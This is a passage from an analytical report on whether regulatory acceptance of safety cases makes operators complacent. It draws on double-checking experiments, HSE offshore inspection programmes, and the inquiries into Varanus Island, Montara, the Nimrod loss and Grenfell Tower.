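Measuring m1 for an oil company is difficult, but psychologists have measured something similar in the laboratory. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked volunteers to search 320 images, made to resemble breast X-rays, for a few hidden letter Es. Some worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second member of a pair, and Cymek later combined their results to calculate how well pairs would have done.

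In the first experiment, with 60 people, neither member of a pair could see what the other had found. People working alone found 40% of the targets and first checkers found 50%, a difference that could have been due to chance. There was no sign that first checkers relaxed because somebody else would look afterwards. Pairs found 71% of the targets, so they missed 29%, about half the share that one person missed alone. In the formula, m0 was 0.60, m1 was 0.50 and q was about 0.58.

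In the second experiment, with 57 people, first checkers knew that their partner would see their marks. They spent 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 seconds for people working alone, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Second checkers saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had in fact scripted these marks to be highly reliable. Second checkers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, significantly less than first checkers but not significantly less than people working alone. For the last quarter of the images, Cymek removed the marks, as if the partner had become tired. Pairs still found 67% of the targets in those images, compared with 36% for one person.

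An operator is like the first checker, because it prepares the safety case before the regulator sees it. If the results carry over, the prospect of assessment is unlikely to make the operator careless, and the greater danger is that the regulator becomes less careful. Cymek describes earlier studies that also suggest this. In one, people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors if a highly reliable person had already checked it. In another, which simulated quality control at a chemical plant, second checkers who saw a reliable partner's ratings did substantially less checking, while first checkers did not reduce theirs. These findings give regulators a reason to be wary of relaxing their checks on companies with good records. ONR considers a licensee's record when it decides how much evidence to sample.

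The results are less encouraging when people share a task at the same time. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), participants watched for failures in an automated system. People who shared the task found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. The effect disappeared when participants expected feedback on their individual performance. Shared monitoring is more like the situation on an operating platform, where the crew, an independent verifier and the regulator's inspectors may all be watching the same equipment. An earlier experiment on error-checking, *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997), found that a backup could strengthen or obscure accountability, depending on the backup's status.

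Other evidence casts doubt on double-checking in general. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare and reported that none had found two people better than one at detecting errors. Cymek's 2024 experiments had a different result, perhaps because the two people worked separately. *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters by having 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. This somewhat supports ONR's reluctance to comment on drafts.

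None of these experiments closely resembles a regulator's acceptance of a safety case. Most participants worked with strangers on a short, artificial task in which mistakes put nobody's life at risk. An operator spends months or years on a safety case and knows much more about the plant than the regulator does. The two checkers in an experiment see the same images, whereas the regulator sees mainly what the operator chooses to write down. The experiments also end once the checking is done, so they cannot show whether people become careless after a favourable decision.

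### Random government inspections

There is better evidence from real workplaces on what happens after an inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms in California that the workplace safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar firms that it had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%, according to a review of the study by the US Department of Labor. The researchers found no effect on jobs or sales.

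Levine (2012) compared the analysis to a clinical trial when he presented it to Congress. The department's reviewers were more cautious and rated the causal evidence as moderate. The researchers did not know which firms had been in the original draw, so they chose a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other characteristics. The reviewers still thought inspections had caused at least part of the improvement, because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

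The same team later found a smaller effect in a randomised trial of 13,251 workplaces, based on a federal programme that used a lottery to choose which dangerous workplaces to inspect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports that injuries serious enough to keep people off work fell by 3% at workplaces chosen for inspection and by 4% at those inspectors actually visited. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the foundation described the result as highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. The effect may be somewhat larger than 4%, because inspectors also visited 24% of the comparison workplaces within three years.

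These studies count against the idea that official oversight usually makes companies careless. Injuries would have risen if firms had relaxed enough after an inspection to outweigh its benefits. But inspectors visit a workplace and can penalise what they find, while acceptance is a decision about a document. The studies also measured ordinary injuries, which are common enough to count, but a company can have few of those and still be at risk of a major explosion.

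An average fall in injuries could also hide opposite reactions to inspection. Firms where inspectors found violations may have improved, while firms that passed may have become a little complacent. An operator with an accepted safety case is more like a firm that passed, and the average does not show how those firms behaved.

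## What does the UK offshore and nuclear record show?

If acceptance makes operators less careful, the British North Sea is a good place to look for the effect. *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996), an article by an HSE inspector, reports that HSE had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations by the end of November 1995. Almost the whole industry therefore obtained its first accepted safety cases within about two and a half years. HSE commissioned research on the change while it was happening, and its inspectors have kept visiting the platforms since. None of this work was designed to measure complacency, though some of it comes close to doing so.

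### HSE's evaluation of 1995

The Health and Safety Commission did not want to wait until 1997 or later to learn whether the new regulations were working, so HSE published early results from five studies in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Aberdeen University researchers carried out three of the studies, in which they interviewed managers, surveyed workers and asked companies what they had spent. HSE staff carried out the other two, using their assessment files to examine what companies had changed and how far risks might fall.

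The researchers chose the companies without HSE's involvement and kept their names confidential, so that managers could speak frankly. They covered 21 duty holders, of which 16 were oil and gas operators and five owned drilling rigs. They interviewed 78 people at these companies and four contractors, from board members to the managers in charge of platforms. Three smaller companies could not spare the time to take part, so the study has less evidence about small firms.

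Most managers supported the regulations. One said they had "forced us to go back to first principles". Others said that knowing HSE would test the safety case had started a useful debate inside the company. This supports the idea that people prepare more carefully when they expect scrutiny, but the managers were judging their own improvement, and the regulator paid for the study.

The 21 companies also disagreed about how much credit the regulations deserved. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other 12 named Lord Cullen's report as the main influence, and one respondent called the regulations a "happy coincidence".

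The spending figures are more persuasive than the interviews. Nineteen companies reported spending about £971 million from 1992 to 1995 in connection with the safety case regime. About £780 million went on physical improvements, including £202 million on refuges, and about £135 million on preparing the safety cases. Companies found it hard to separate this spending from what they would have done anyway after Piper Alpha, but the large share spent on physical improvements shows that the industry was not only producing paperwork.

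### What the workers thought

In early 1995 the researchers gave questionnaires to workers waiting for helicopters at ten heliports and to others flying between Aberdeen and Shetland. They got 1,102 back.

More than 90% of respondents recognised a correct definition of a safety case. But almost one in four thought safety cases were instructions from HSE to make improvements, and more than one in five thought HSE was responsible for producing them. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have held inconsistent views. Safety representatives were less likely than other workers to know that managers had to consult them about the safety case.

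A worker who thinks HSE wrote the document may also assume that HSE checked the facts, which could make the worker less likely to question it. The researchers did not report whether people who made this mistake behaved any differently.

They also asked workers how they felt about their own safety, given that every installation would need a safety case accepted by HSE. Seventy-two percent said they felt more confident that somebody was managing or reducing the risks. Most of the others felt no different, and only eight people felt less confident.

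The 72% figure measures how well workers believed the risks were controlled, not how vigilant they were, so it doesn't establish that they were complacent. Their confidence may have been justified, since companies were rebuilding refuges and fitting gas detectors at the time. Confident workers might also report more faults, because they would expect the company to fix them.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that vigilance had grown. More than 80% thought that both managers and workers gave safety more attention than before 1988, and very few thought they gave it less. The biggest change workers reported in their own work over the previous two years was that people were more aware of safety and took more care. But Piper Alpha happened in 1988 and would have made most people more careful under any regulations. Respondents also saw much less change in the year before the survey.

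The timing of the survey is a bigger problem. By the end of March 1995, HSE had accepted only 89 of the 216 safety cases submitted for existing installations, so many respondents must have worked on platforms that were still waiting for a decision. Their answers concern the prospect of acceptance, but any complacency would come after it. HSE could have learned more by comparing overdue maintenance or fault reports on platforms that already had acceptance with those on platforms still waiting, but the evaluation contains no such comparison.

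### What changed during assessment

HSE told companies about its concerns in "issue notes", which it graded by severity. By March 1995 it had sent 13 notes about problems that a company had to resolve before acceptance, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. Companies had resolved 545 of the 588.

Some of these notes led to substantial changes. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. The owner of a drilling rig agreed to protect the routes to its lifeboats from heat. Another owner, which had not shown that the risks on its rig were tolerable, withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. The major changes cost between about £10,000 and about £8 million.

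Most notes had less effect. HSE looked at the replies in a limited number of cases and found that about 10% of the notes had led to tangible safety improvements, about 45% had led companies to clarify their argument, and the remaining 45% had only produced more information. This may be because the assessors were mainly improving a document. HSE preferred the explanation that operators had already fixed many problems because they knew an assessor was coming. It thought this indirect effect might be at least as large as the direct one, but admitted that it was hard to measure.

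HSE refused none of the 225 cases, which makes acceptance look like a formality, but the withdrawn rig shows that a record without refusals can omit a failure. Baily adds that HSE accepted many cases only after the companies had committed to major improvement programmes. In those cases, the benefit of assessment depended on what the companies did after acceptance.

### The predicted fall in deaths

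For each of the 13 installations whose safety cases contained suitable figures, HSE multiplied the estimated chance that a worker would be killed in a year by the number of workers, both on board and on leave.

One platform, for example, had been producing since 1978 and held 155 people at a time, so about 310 worked there in all. The operator estimated each worker's annual risk of death at 3.9 in 1,000, or about 1.2 expected deaths a year among all 310. Its planned improvements would reduce the risk to 0.83 in 1,000, or about 0.26 expected deaths a year. For all 13 installations together, HSE calculated that expected deaths would fall by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19.

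These were predictions, not counts of people killed, and the operators and their contractors had made them in documents they wanted HSE to accept. Much of the work was still to be done. The 13 installations employed only about 8% of the offshore workforce. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and their owners were already modifying them, partly for commercial reasons.

HSE therefore wrote only of a "potential" reduction with several causes. A year later, Baily cited the same figure as an estimate that the safety case regime had already cut average risk by about 70%. The prediction was about better equipment, so even if it was accurate, it could not show whether people stayed careful once they had that equipment.

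HSE intended to return to the subject when it had more experience. AUPEC, a consultancy in Aberdeen, later wrote *Evaluation of the offshore safety legislative regime* (1999) for HSE's policy staff. This is probably the follow-up that Wilkinson describes as more detailed about both successes and failures but still positive overall.

### A document written to be accepted

The most direct evidence about acceptance comes from Baily, who had worked on HSE's assessments since 1993. He described a "temptation" to treat acceptance as the end of a project, when it should be one stage in a continuing analysis of risk.

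He gave two reasons for this. Onshore project teams had usually managed the work with a lot of help from consultants, who left once HSE had accepted the case. Offshore crews then had a document full of technical analysis that they found hard to connect with their daily work. Baily said practice on a platform could easily drift far from what the company had promised. By the summer of 1996, inspectors had already used their legal powers to make a duty holder keep a commitment to give people essential information on hazards.

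Baily had seen many safety cases and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in a system he was otherwise praising. But he did not say how many companies had given in to the temptation. His first reason is also partly about consultants, who would leave after finishing a report whether or not a regulator had to accept it.

Wilkinson thought HSE had contributed to the problem. In the early years, its inspectors pressed for a lot of detail so that they could judge the argument and have precise statements to enforce if the operator later did something else. The documents grew, and companies wrote them mainly to win acceptance, with less thought for their own staff. He believed companies had since improved matters with summaries and electronic versions.

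He also described a misleading numerical risk assessment of a gas platform where the main export pipeline ran through a corridor next to the living quarters. The assessment appeared to show that no changes were necessary, but applying good engineering practice led to stronger blast walls, better pipe supports and an automatic system for releasing pressure. An operator that cared only about acceptance might have relied on the assessment and made no changes.

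Sixteen years after Wilkinson, two Aberdeen consultants, Thompson and Taylor (2018), thought safety cases had become worse. In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, they described safety cases of more than 800 pages that sat on a shelf once the regulator had accepted them. They believed that safety cases had originally challenged how companies designed and ran their platforms, but that people now saw the process as box-ticking. They called this "at best ill-advised and at worst dangerous".

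They blamed the length of safety cases largely on how the regulator assessed them. It had published nearly 20 templates and guides for its specialists, covering subjects from diving to corrosion, and each specialist needed a different kind of detail. A process engineer might want the size of the opening in a relief valve. Other rules added information about lavatories and room temperatures, which has little to do with major accidents. The number of regulations had also risen from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015.

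Thompson and Taylor wrote as practitioners and did not survey how often crews used their safety cases. They wanted to keep the regime but shorten the document to cover the equipment that prevents major accidents, with links to the rest. They also wrote that, after acceptance, the regulator could comment only on material changes and on failures to follow the case. In fact the regulator can order a review or direct a revision at any time, so their remark suggests that acceptance can seem more final than it is, even to experts.

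Wilkinson warned that the public and the media might think a regulator had failed if it had accepted the safety case of an installation that later had a major accident. He thought this would be fair if the regulator had accepted a precaution that plainly could not work. In his experience that was unlikely, because accidents usually happened when operators fell short of the standards they had set themselves. The deaths on Brent Bravo fit that pattern. However, as an official who worked on safety cases, Wilkinson had some interest in distinguishing the regulator's failures from the operator's.

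### Key Programme 3

Key Programme 3 was HSE's largest check on what happened after acceptance. It was a series of inspections between 2004 and 2007 that concentrated on the maintenance of safety-critical equipment. Inspectors covered nearly 100 installations run by 33 duty holders, according to Taf Powell, then head of HSE's Offshore Division, in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* (2008).

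Teams of three inspectors, two of them specialists, rated each topic red, amber or green. According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, red meant a major failing or a breach of the law, amber an isolated failure or an incomplete system, and green that the topic was in order.

According to the trade website Offshore Technology, 58% of installations scored red or amber for the physical state of the plant. It adds that "16% of these" were red, which could mean 16% of all the installations or 16% of those that scored red or amber. HSE served 18 improvement or prohibition notices on matters of this kind between March 2005 and October 2007. Inspectors also found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance, according to *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009), a report in the safety magazine SHP. *UK's HSE criticizes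 North Sea energy structure* (Izundu, 2007) reported HSE's warning that companies could face closure or prosecution if they did not improve.

Inspectors' main concerns about equipment included the ventilation and doors of refuges, and the deluge systems that spray water on a fire. All of these had been issues at the time of Piper Alpha. Companies often had not set a measurable standard for the equipment, such as a maximum time for a valve to close, so their onshore managers could not tell whether it was good enough. Some used the same standard on all their installations, even though the equipment differed.

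Powell mainly blamed financial pressure and management. Oil prices were low in the 1990s, companies cut staff and maintenance, and some never caught up when prices recovered. Senior managers gave maintenance too little priority and tended to watch figures on ordinary injuries more closely than early signs of a major accident. Steve Walker, another HSE manager, told Offshore Technology that companies had lost focus because they did not expect the industry to last much longer. Neither man named the regulator's acceptance of safety cases as a cause.

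Two of Powell's findings concern the safety case. The first was evidence that workers did not understand how the safety case related to the equipment they looked after. A technician who does not know that the refuge depends on a particular damper may see no harm in postponing its repair.

The second was that many companies claimed in their safety cases to manage safety better than average through continuous improvement, although few had any formal structure for achieving it. HSE had accepted those cases, including claims that later inspection did not support. This is foreseeable when a regulator assesses documents without checking the facts in them.

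Chris Allen of the trade association Oil & Gas UK did not accept that the installations were unsafe, arguing that HSE would have had a duty to shut them down if they were. He acknowledged that companies had cut maintenance too far, and said the industry was now spending heavily to put it right. But he was treating the regulator's decision not to close a platform as evidence that the platform was safe. This is the clearest sign in these sources of someone in the industry relying on the regulator's judgement, although he was defending his members in public, not making a decision about maintenance.

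However, one comparison from Key Programme 3 suggests that outside checks do not generally make owners careless. The ten mobile drilling rigs that HSE inspected were checked more heavily than the production installations and were in better physical condition, although their safety-critical equipment was no better maintained. Powell gave several possible reasons for their better condition, including simpler equipment, a resale value worth protecting, frequent client audits and regular inspections by ship classification societies. Ten rigs are too few to settle the matter, and their simpler equipment may explain most of the difference.

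### Later inspections

In July 2008 the government asked HSE to review the industry's progress. HSE's *KP3 Review* found the following year that companies had made good progress but needed to do more to keep it up. Companies had also agreed on two shared measures of the condition of their equipment, according to Energy Voice. HSE then ran a fourth programme on ageing installations.

By 2018 HSE was worried again, this time about what it called stagnating safety performance. According to HSE's *Process safety leadership of offshore operators* (2025), the regulator challenged the industry to respond, then inspected a sample of 13 production operators to see whether they had. HSE says the inspections led to major improvements, but it was reporting on its own programme.

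In 2024, HSE made 125 planned inspections on 102 installations and gave 477 scores for particular topics. Of these scores, 30% were poor or worse, and HSE recorded 616 failures to comply, most often in maintenance, according to Moore (2025), in *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards*, a summary by a safety trainer. HSE served 23 enforcement notices and prosecuted nobody. It inspects poor performers more often, so the 30% probably overstates the problem across the industry. The scores cannot be compared directly with the 58% from Key Programme 3, because HSE rated different things on a different scale.

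Nobody died in an offshore accident in 2024. *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025), by the trade body OEUK, also reports that there had been no major release of oil or gas for five years and that maintenance backlogs were falling. Major releases are rare, so a few years without one are not strong evidence of safety. Nor do poor inspection scores mean that a disaster is about to happen.

In December 2025 HSE reported problems with isolation, which means shutting off equipment and making it safe before anyone works on it. According to HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025), some companies had set lower standards than HSE's guidance required, and electronic systems encouraged staff to copy old risk assessments into new ones. Copying an assessment shows a loss of vigilance, but people do this with routine forms that no regulator has to accept, so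 regulatory acceptance may not be the cause. HSE also promised new inspection guidance so that operators would know what it would assess. That should help them comply, but it may encourage some to prepare for the inspector instead of examining the job.

HSE has not repeated the 1995 surveys in any of this work. When it reviewed the 2015 regulations, it chose to rely on evidence the European Commission had already collected rather than do costly research of its own.

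### The nuclear industry

There is less evidence about nuclear licensees. ONR has warned that some may wrongly assume it has accepted an early draft, but has not published figures on how often this happens.

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, carried out the latest official review and was more concerned about excessive caution. It reported in November 2025 that risk aversion and complicated regulation were making nuclear projects slow and expensive. The government accepted its recommendations in principle that month.

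Excessive caution and deference to the regulator can go together. Suppose a licensee adds a third backup pump that its own engineers consider unnecessary, because it expects ONR to ask for one. The licensee is being cautious, but it has let a guess about the regulator's opinion replace its own judgement of what is reasonably practicable. The immediate effect is wasted money and time. Safety may also suffer if the work takes engineers away from a more serious hazard or if they get out of the habit of deciding for themselves.

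This differs from the dependence Baily described offshore, where the danger was that companies would stop thinking about the safety case once they had permission. The Taskforce's complaint is mostly about what happens before permission, so it is weak evidence about whether licensees relax afterwards.

### Acceptance or poor upkeep?

Corroded pipes and overdue repairs are evidence of neglect after acceptance, but they don't show that acceptance caused it. All the platforms in Key Programme 3 should have had accepted safety cases, so HSE had no others to compare them with. The cuts in maintenance also came in the same decade as the first acceptances, which makes their effects hard to separate. Low oil prices and staff cuts are enough to explain the neglect, even if operators did not become complacent because the regulator had accepted their safety cases. The poor scores of 2024 don't show that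 acceptance caused neglect either.

Baily's account, the workers' confusion about who wrote safety cases and Allen's defence of the industry bear more directly on how people understand the regulator's role. They suggest that some people overestimated what HSE had done, or stopped working on a safety case once HSE had accepted it. But none of them links this to a particular piece of neglected equipment.

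It is plausible that the need for acceptance encouraged companies to write for specialists, that the documents became too long for crews to use as a result, and that crews therefore did not learn which equipment the safety case depended on. Practitioners' accounts support the first two steps and Key Programme 3 supports the last, but none of these studies followed a single installation through all three.

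Onshore chemical plants would make a useful comparison, because they do not need the regulator's acceptance to keep operating. If offshore companies had neglected maintenance more than chemical companies under similar financial pressure, that would be some evidence against requiring acceptance. HSE regulates both industries and could make the comparison from its inspection records.

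## What have inquiries found about operators who relied on official sign-off?

Inspection records can show how many valves were neglected in an industry, but they seldom show why a particular engineer neglected one. A public inquiry can ask that engineer, and can also find out what people believed a regulator or reviewer had already checked.

Inquiries examined official sign-off after four accidents: a pipeline explosion at Varanus Island in Western Australia in 2008, the Montara oil well blowout in 2009, the loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, and the fire at Grenfell Tower in London in 2017. Australia regulates offshore safety through safety cases much as Britain does, but the decisions that mattered at Montara were approvals of drilling plans. At Grenfell, a council building inspector passed the work. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an independent adviser and the Ministry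 of Defence's own project team signed it off, with no separate regulator involved.

### Varanus Island

In 2008 the American company Apache Energy ran a plant on Varanus Island that processed offshore gas and piped it to the mainland. On 3 June a corroded 12-inch pipeline ruptured and exploded. The explosion hurt nobody, but Western Australia lost about a third of its gas supply. JNRC's *Learning Opportunity Notification (LON)* (2024) puts the loss to the plant at A$60 million, and Boiling Cold's *The Varanus Island gas explosion that shook the WA economy* puts the total cost at A$2.4 billion to A$3 billion.

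Apache held its pipeline licence under state law, which the Department of Industry and Resources administered. Another state department dealt with workplace safety, and the National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority (NOPSA) regulated safety offshore. The three had written agreements on how to work together, but state officials still seem to have been unsure who was doing what. *West Australian gas explosion cuts state’s energy supplies* (Lopez, 2008), an article for the World Socialist Web Site, drew on press reports of a memo in which the industry department appeared not to know whether it or NOPSA carried out the safety checks. The website is partisan, but official investigators later reached a similar view of the arrangements.

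The industry department asked NOPSA to investigate, which was an awkward choice because NOPSA's own part in checking the pipeline was in doubt. According to Neftegaz.RU's *Apache may be to blame for explosion*, NOPSA blamed a poor anti-corrosion coating, poor protection of the pipe where it crossed the beach, and Apache's inspection and monitoring. NOPSA also thought Apache might have committed offences under two pipeline Acts.

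The state's mines minister, Norman Moore, released NOPSA's findings that October and said the safety case regime made the operator responsible for controlling hazards. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Varanus Island Report released* (2008) reports that Apache called the findings premature and based on an incomplete investigation. Moore was also disappointed with the investigation's limited terms of reference, according to the Government of Western Australia's *Minister releases full report into Varanus Island gas pipeline explosion*.

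In January 2009 the state and federal governments appointed Kym Bills, who ran the federal transport safety bureau, and David Agostini, a former oil and gas executive, to investigate further. Apache went to the Federal Court to stop them from using documents that the state had compelled it to produce, and won in May. Bills and Agostini then had to split their work. They wrote a report on offshore regulation for the federal minister and finished the accident investigation separately, as inspectors under the state's pipeline law.

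In the federal report, *Offshore Petroleum Safety Regulation*, Bills and Agostini (2009) described a "confusing mishmash" of jurisdictions and procedures, made worse by poor relationships among the regulators. They thought these conditions made an operator's serious failings far less likely to come to light. They also thought NOPSA was seriously understaffed and its audits of high-pressure pipelines were too shallow. Among other changes, they recommended giving NOPSA authority over pipelines on the islands that export gas.

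Further litigation by Apache and its partners delayed the accident report's public release until May 2012. According to the Government of Western Australia's *Varanus Island Investigation Report released*, the report concluded that the operator and the regulators had all contributed, but held Apache ultimately responsible for keeping the site in good repair. Business News quoted its finding that the risk was "not only foreseeable but to some extent foreseen" by the company. According to Boiling Cold, the investigators also pointed to Apache's focus on cost and urgency, and to a confused understanding of the system meant to prevent corrosion.

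Those reasons can explain the neglect without any influence from a regulator. Apache had partly foreseen the danger, so it was not simply waiting for an official to find it. It may have taken some comfort from its licence, but a finding that everyone contributed does not establish that Apache relied on the regulators. The regulators' confusion is better evidence about their own conduct, since each agency could suppose that another was checking the pipe.

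The state prosecuted Apache, but the case collapsed in March 2012, partly because a regulator had classified a section of the pipeline as "piping" instead of "pipeline", according to Boiling Cold. Apache still had the duty to maintain the pipe, even though the regulator's mistake helped end the attempt to hold the company liable.

### Montara

On 21 August 2009 oil and gas burst from a well at the Montara field, about 250 kilometres off Australia's north-west coast. All 69 people on the platform and the drilling rig escaped, but the well flowed into the Timor Sea for just over ten weeks. The operator was PTTEP Australasia, a subsidiary of a Thai oil company. NOPSA was responsible for the safety of the installation but not for the well, which the Northern Territory's Department of Resources supervised. The department approved each drilling programme and the company's plan for managing the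 well, which included its construction standards.

David Borthwick, a former senior civil servant, led the inquiry into the Montara blowout. His *Report of the Montara Commission of Inquiry* (2010) traced the blowout to work done in March 2009, when the company closed the well temporarily so that the rig could go elsewhere. Cement at the bottom of the steel lining was supposed to hold back the oil. The cementing went visibly wrong, and fluid had probably weakened the cement, but nobody pressure-tested it, even though the company's own standards required it. The company had also planned to fit two caps higher up, but it fitted only one and did not test it in place.

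When the rig returned in August, the crew discovered that a cap was missing. Without it, the threads on the lining had corroded, so the crew removed the remaining cap to clean them. A manager decided not to put that cap back. The well then depended entirely on the untested cement, and it blew out 15 hours later.

Borthwick criticised two of the department's decisions in particular. First, the department let the company close the well with caps instead of a cement plug, giving preliminary approval within 30 minutes of the application. The department had no real experience of the caps, and the company's information was seriously deficient. The caps' manufacturer told the inquiry that it had not intended them as a barrier against a blowout. Second, the department approved a drilling programme in July 2009 that would leave the well open to the air, with one barrier, for at least 36 hours. Good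 practice required at least two tested barriers. The regulators in Victoria and Western Australia told Borthwick that they would probably not have approved the programme.

But he also found that the blowout would probably not have happened if the company had followed its own standards and the practices the department had approved. These findings are compatible, because one properly tested barrier would probably have held, and a second would have protected the well if the first had failed. The company also failed to tell the department about the missing cap, the removal of the other cap or the decision not to replace it. It treated this as a change in the order of work.

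The operator at Montara departed from its approved plan whenever that was convenient. At times it rested a blowout preventer, a heavy valve assembly, on the well instead of fitting a cap that the regulator required. Montara is therefore a poor example of an operator trusting an approval and carrying out the approved plan.

Borthwick did find that "the minimalist approach to regulatory oversight" had contributed to the company's lax standards, and that the company treated the department as a "soft touch". He gave the 30-minute approval as an example. The approval is good evidence that the department asked little, but weaker evidence that the engineers would have tested the cement for a stricter regulator, because some of them had misunderstood their own standards and others had not recognised that the cementing had failed.

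If the lax oversight did make a difference, it was probably because the company did not expect difficult questions. An operator in that position knows that nobody has looked hard at its plan, so it does not believe that an expert has confirmed the plan is safe.

In its defence, the Northern Territory Government pointed out that the law put the onus for safety on operators, and its submission to the inquiry maintained that all its approvals had met the legal requirements. Borthwick rejected this defence and accused the department of a "profound misunderstanding" of goal-setting regulation. He thought a regulator that gave companies more freedom had to probe their plans and check that they followed them. The department had devoted effectively one person to the task. It received the company's daily drilling reports, which clearly showed what had gone wrong with the cement, but noticed none of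 the failures.

The principle that safety is the operator's responsibility did some harm at Montara, because the regulator treated it as a reason to do less. Borthwick still insisted that nothing should detract from the operator's primary responsibility. In a statement carried by Scoop, the federal resources minister also blamed both the operator and the regulator, and said the blowout had been preventable.

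### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft in RAF service since 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had reached a hot-air duct in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not get to. The danger came from design changes made decades earlier.

Military aircraft had needed safety cases since 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how the sign-off went wrong.

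BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". One of these was H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct. At meetings in 2004, the company gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how much was outstanding. QinetiQ sent a badly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

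The project team had given the task to a fairly junior person with too little supervision. The team did not read the reports carefully or check them, but it signed them off too. It then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed the fire risk as "tolerable". The same kind of duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a warning.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. He wrote that BAE Systems had lulled the project team and QinetiQ "into a false sense of security", and that the project team had "outsourced its thinking". In his speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), he listed the mistaken assumptions behind the accident, including that the ministry could relax once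 it had given the safety case to the original manufacturer.

Reliance is easier to establish here than in either Australian case, because the people who signed had not read what they were signing. They must have been relying on somebody else's work, or on nothing at all. But Haddon-Cave found that people already widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which made the safety case a paperwork exercise from the start. The signatures confirmed that belief, and it is hard to say whether the project team would have looked harder without an independent adviser. The team was also coping with years of budget cuts and reorganisation, which Haddon-Cave regarded as a major cause of the accident.

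A team that hears from the manufacturer that the work is complete has a better excuse than one that never asks. Haddon-Cave accepted that BAE Systems had misled its customer, but thought an intelligent customer would have read the reports and found the gaps. After the review came out, BAE Systems said nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident, and QinetiQ said it would learn from the findings, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

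The extra signatures did not move the blame from one organisation to another. Haddon-Cave criticised ten individuals: three from BAE Systems, three from the project team, two from QinetiQ, and two who had run the ministry's logistics organisation. He also complained that the ministry's complexity had diluted responsibility so much that it was hard to tell who was accountable for what.

### Grenfell Tower

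The fire at Grenfell Tower on 14 June 2017 killed 72 people. It spread rapidly up the outside, mainly because a recent refurbishment had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily. The refurbishment's architect was Studio E, the main contractor was Rydon, the cladding subcontractor was Harley and the fire engineer was Exova. Building control officers at the local council, the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, had to check the plans and the finished work against the Building Regulations.

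*Phase 2 Report* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), the final report of the public inquiry, explains that a council normally has five weeks to pass or reject a full set of plans and can issue a completion certificate when the work is finished. The certificate is evidence that the work complies with the regulations, but it is not conclusive. Like acceptance of an offshore safety case, it does not guarantee safety.

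Studio E applied in August 2014, after some demolition had begun. It sent drawings seven weeks later, and some were out of date. They did not identify the insulation, and they showed zinc panels although the project was about to use aluminium. On 10 November a colleague told the council's surveyor, John Hoban, that building control could not approve the plans without more information about the smoke ventilation. Eight days later Hoban told Studio E that a formal decision would follow shortly. The inquiry found no evidence that the council ever sent one. Hoban believed he had made approval conditional on the outside walls following official fire guidance, but the council had no record of any conditions. He had a completion certificate issued in July 2016 and later accepted that this was wrong.

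Nobody on the design side had checked the materials properly either. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that Studio E believed Harley was responsible for making sure the cladding design complied, while Harley assumed Studio E had already made sure the original specification did. When Harley substituted a different insulation, Studio E's architect accepted it without checking that it was suitable. Rydon left such matters to Harley. The contracts did not support these assumptions. They required Studio E to seek to ensure that every design complied, and they made Rydon answerable for all of the design work.

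The inquiry's clearest finding about reliance on an official was that Harley had not concerned itself enough with fire safety, apparently because it thought that others on the project, and ultimately building control, would make sure the design was safe. The panel said "apparently" because it was inferring what Harley thought from the firm's conduct and evidence. Harley was counting on the other firms as well as the council, so it might have been just as careless if there had been no building inspector.

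Studio E's behaviour is harder to explain as reliance on the council. An architect relying on an inspector to find mistakes would have good reason to send complete and accurate drawings, but Studio E sent information in pieces and never supplied a full description of the outside wall. It may have regarded building control as a formality and expected approval more than a check of its work.

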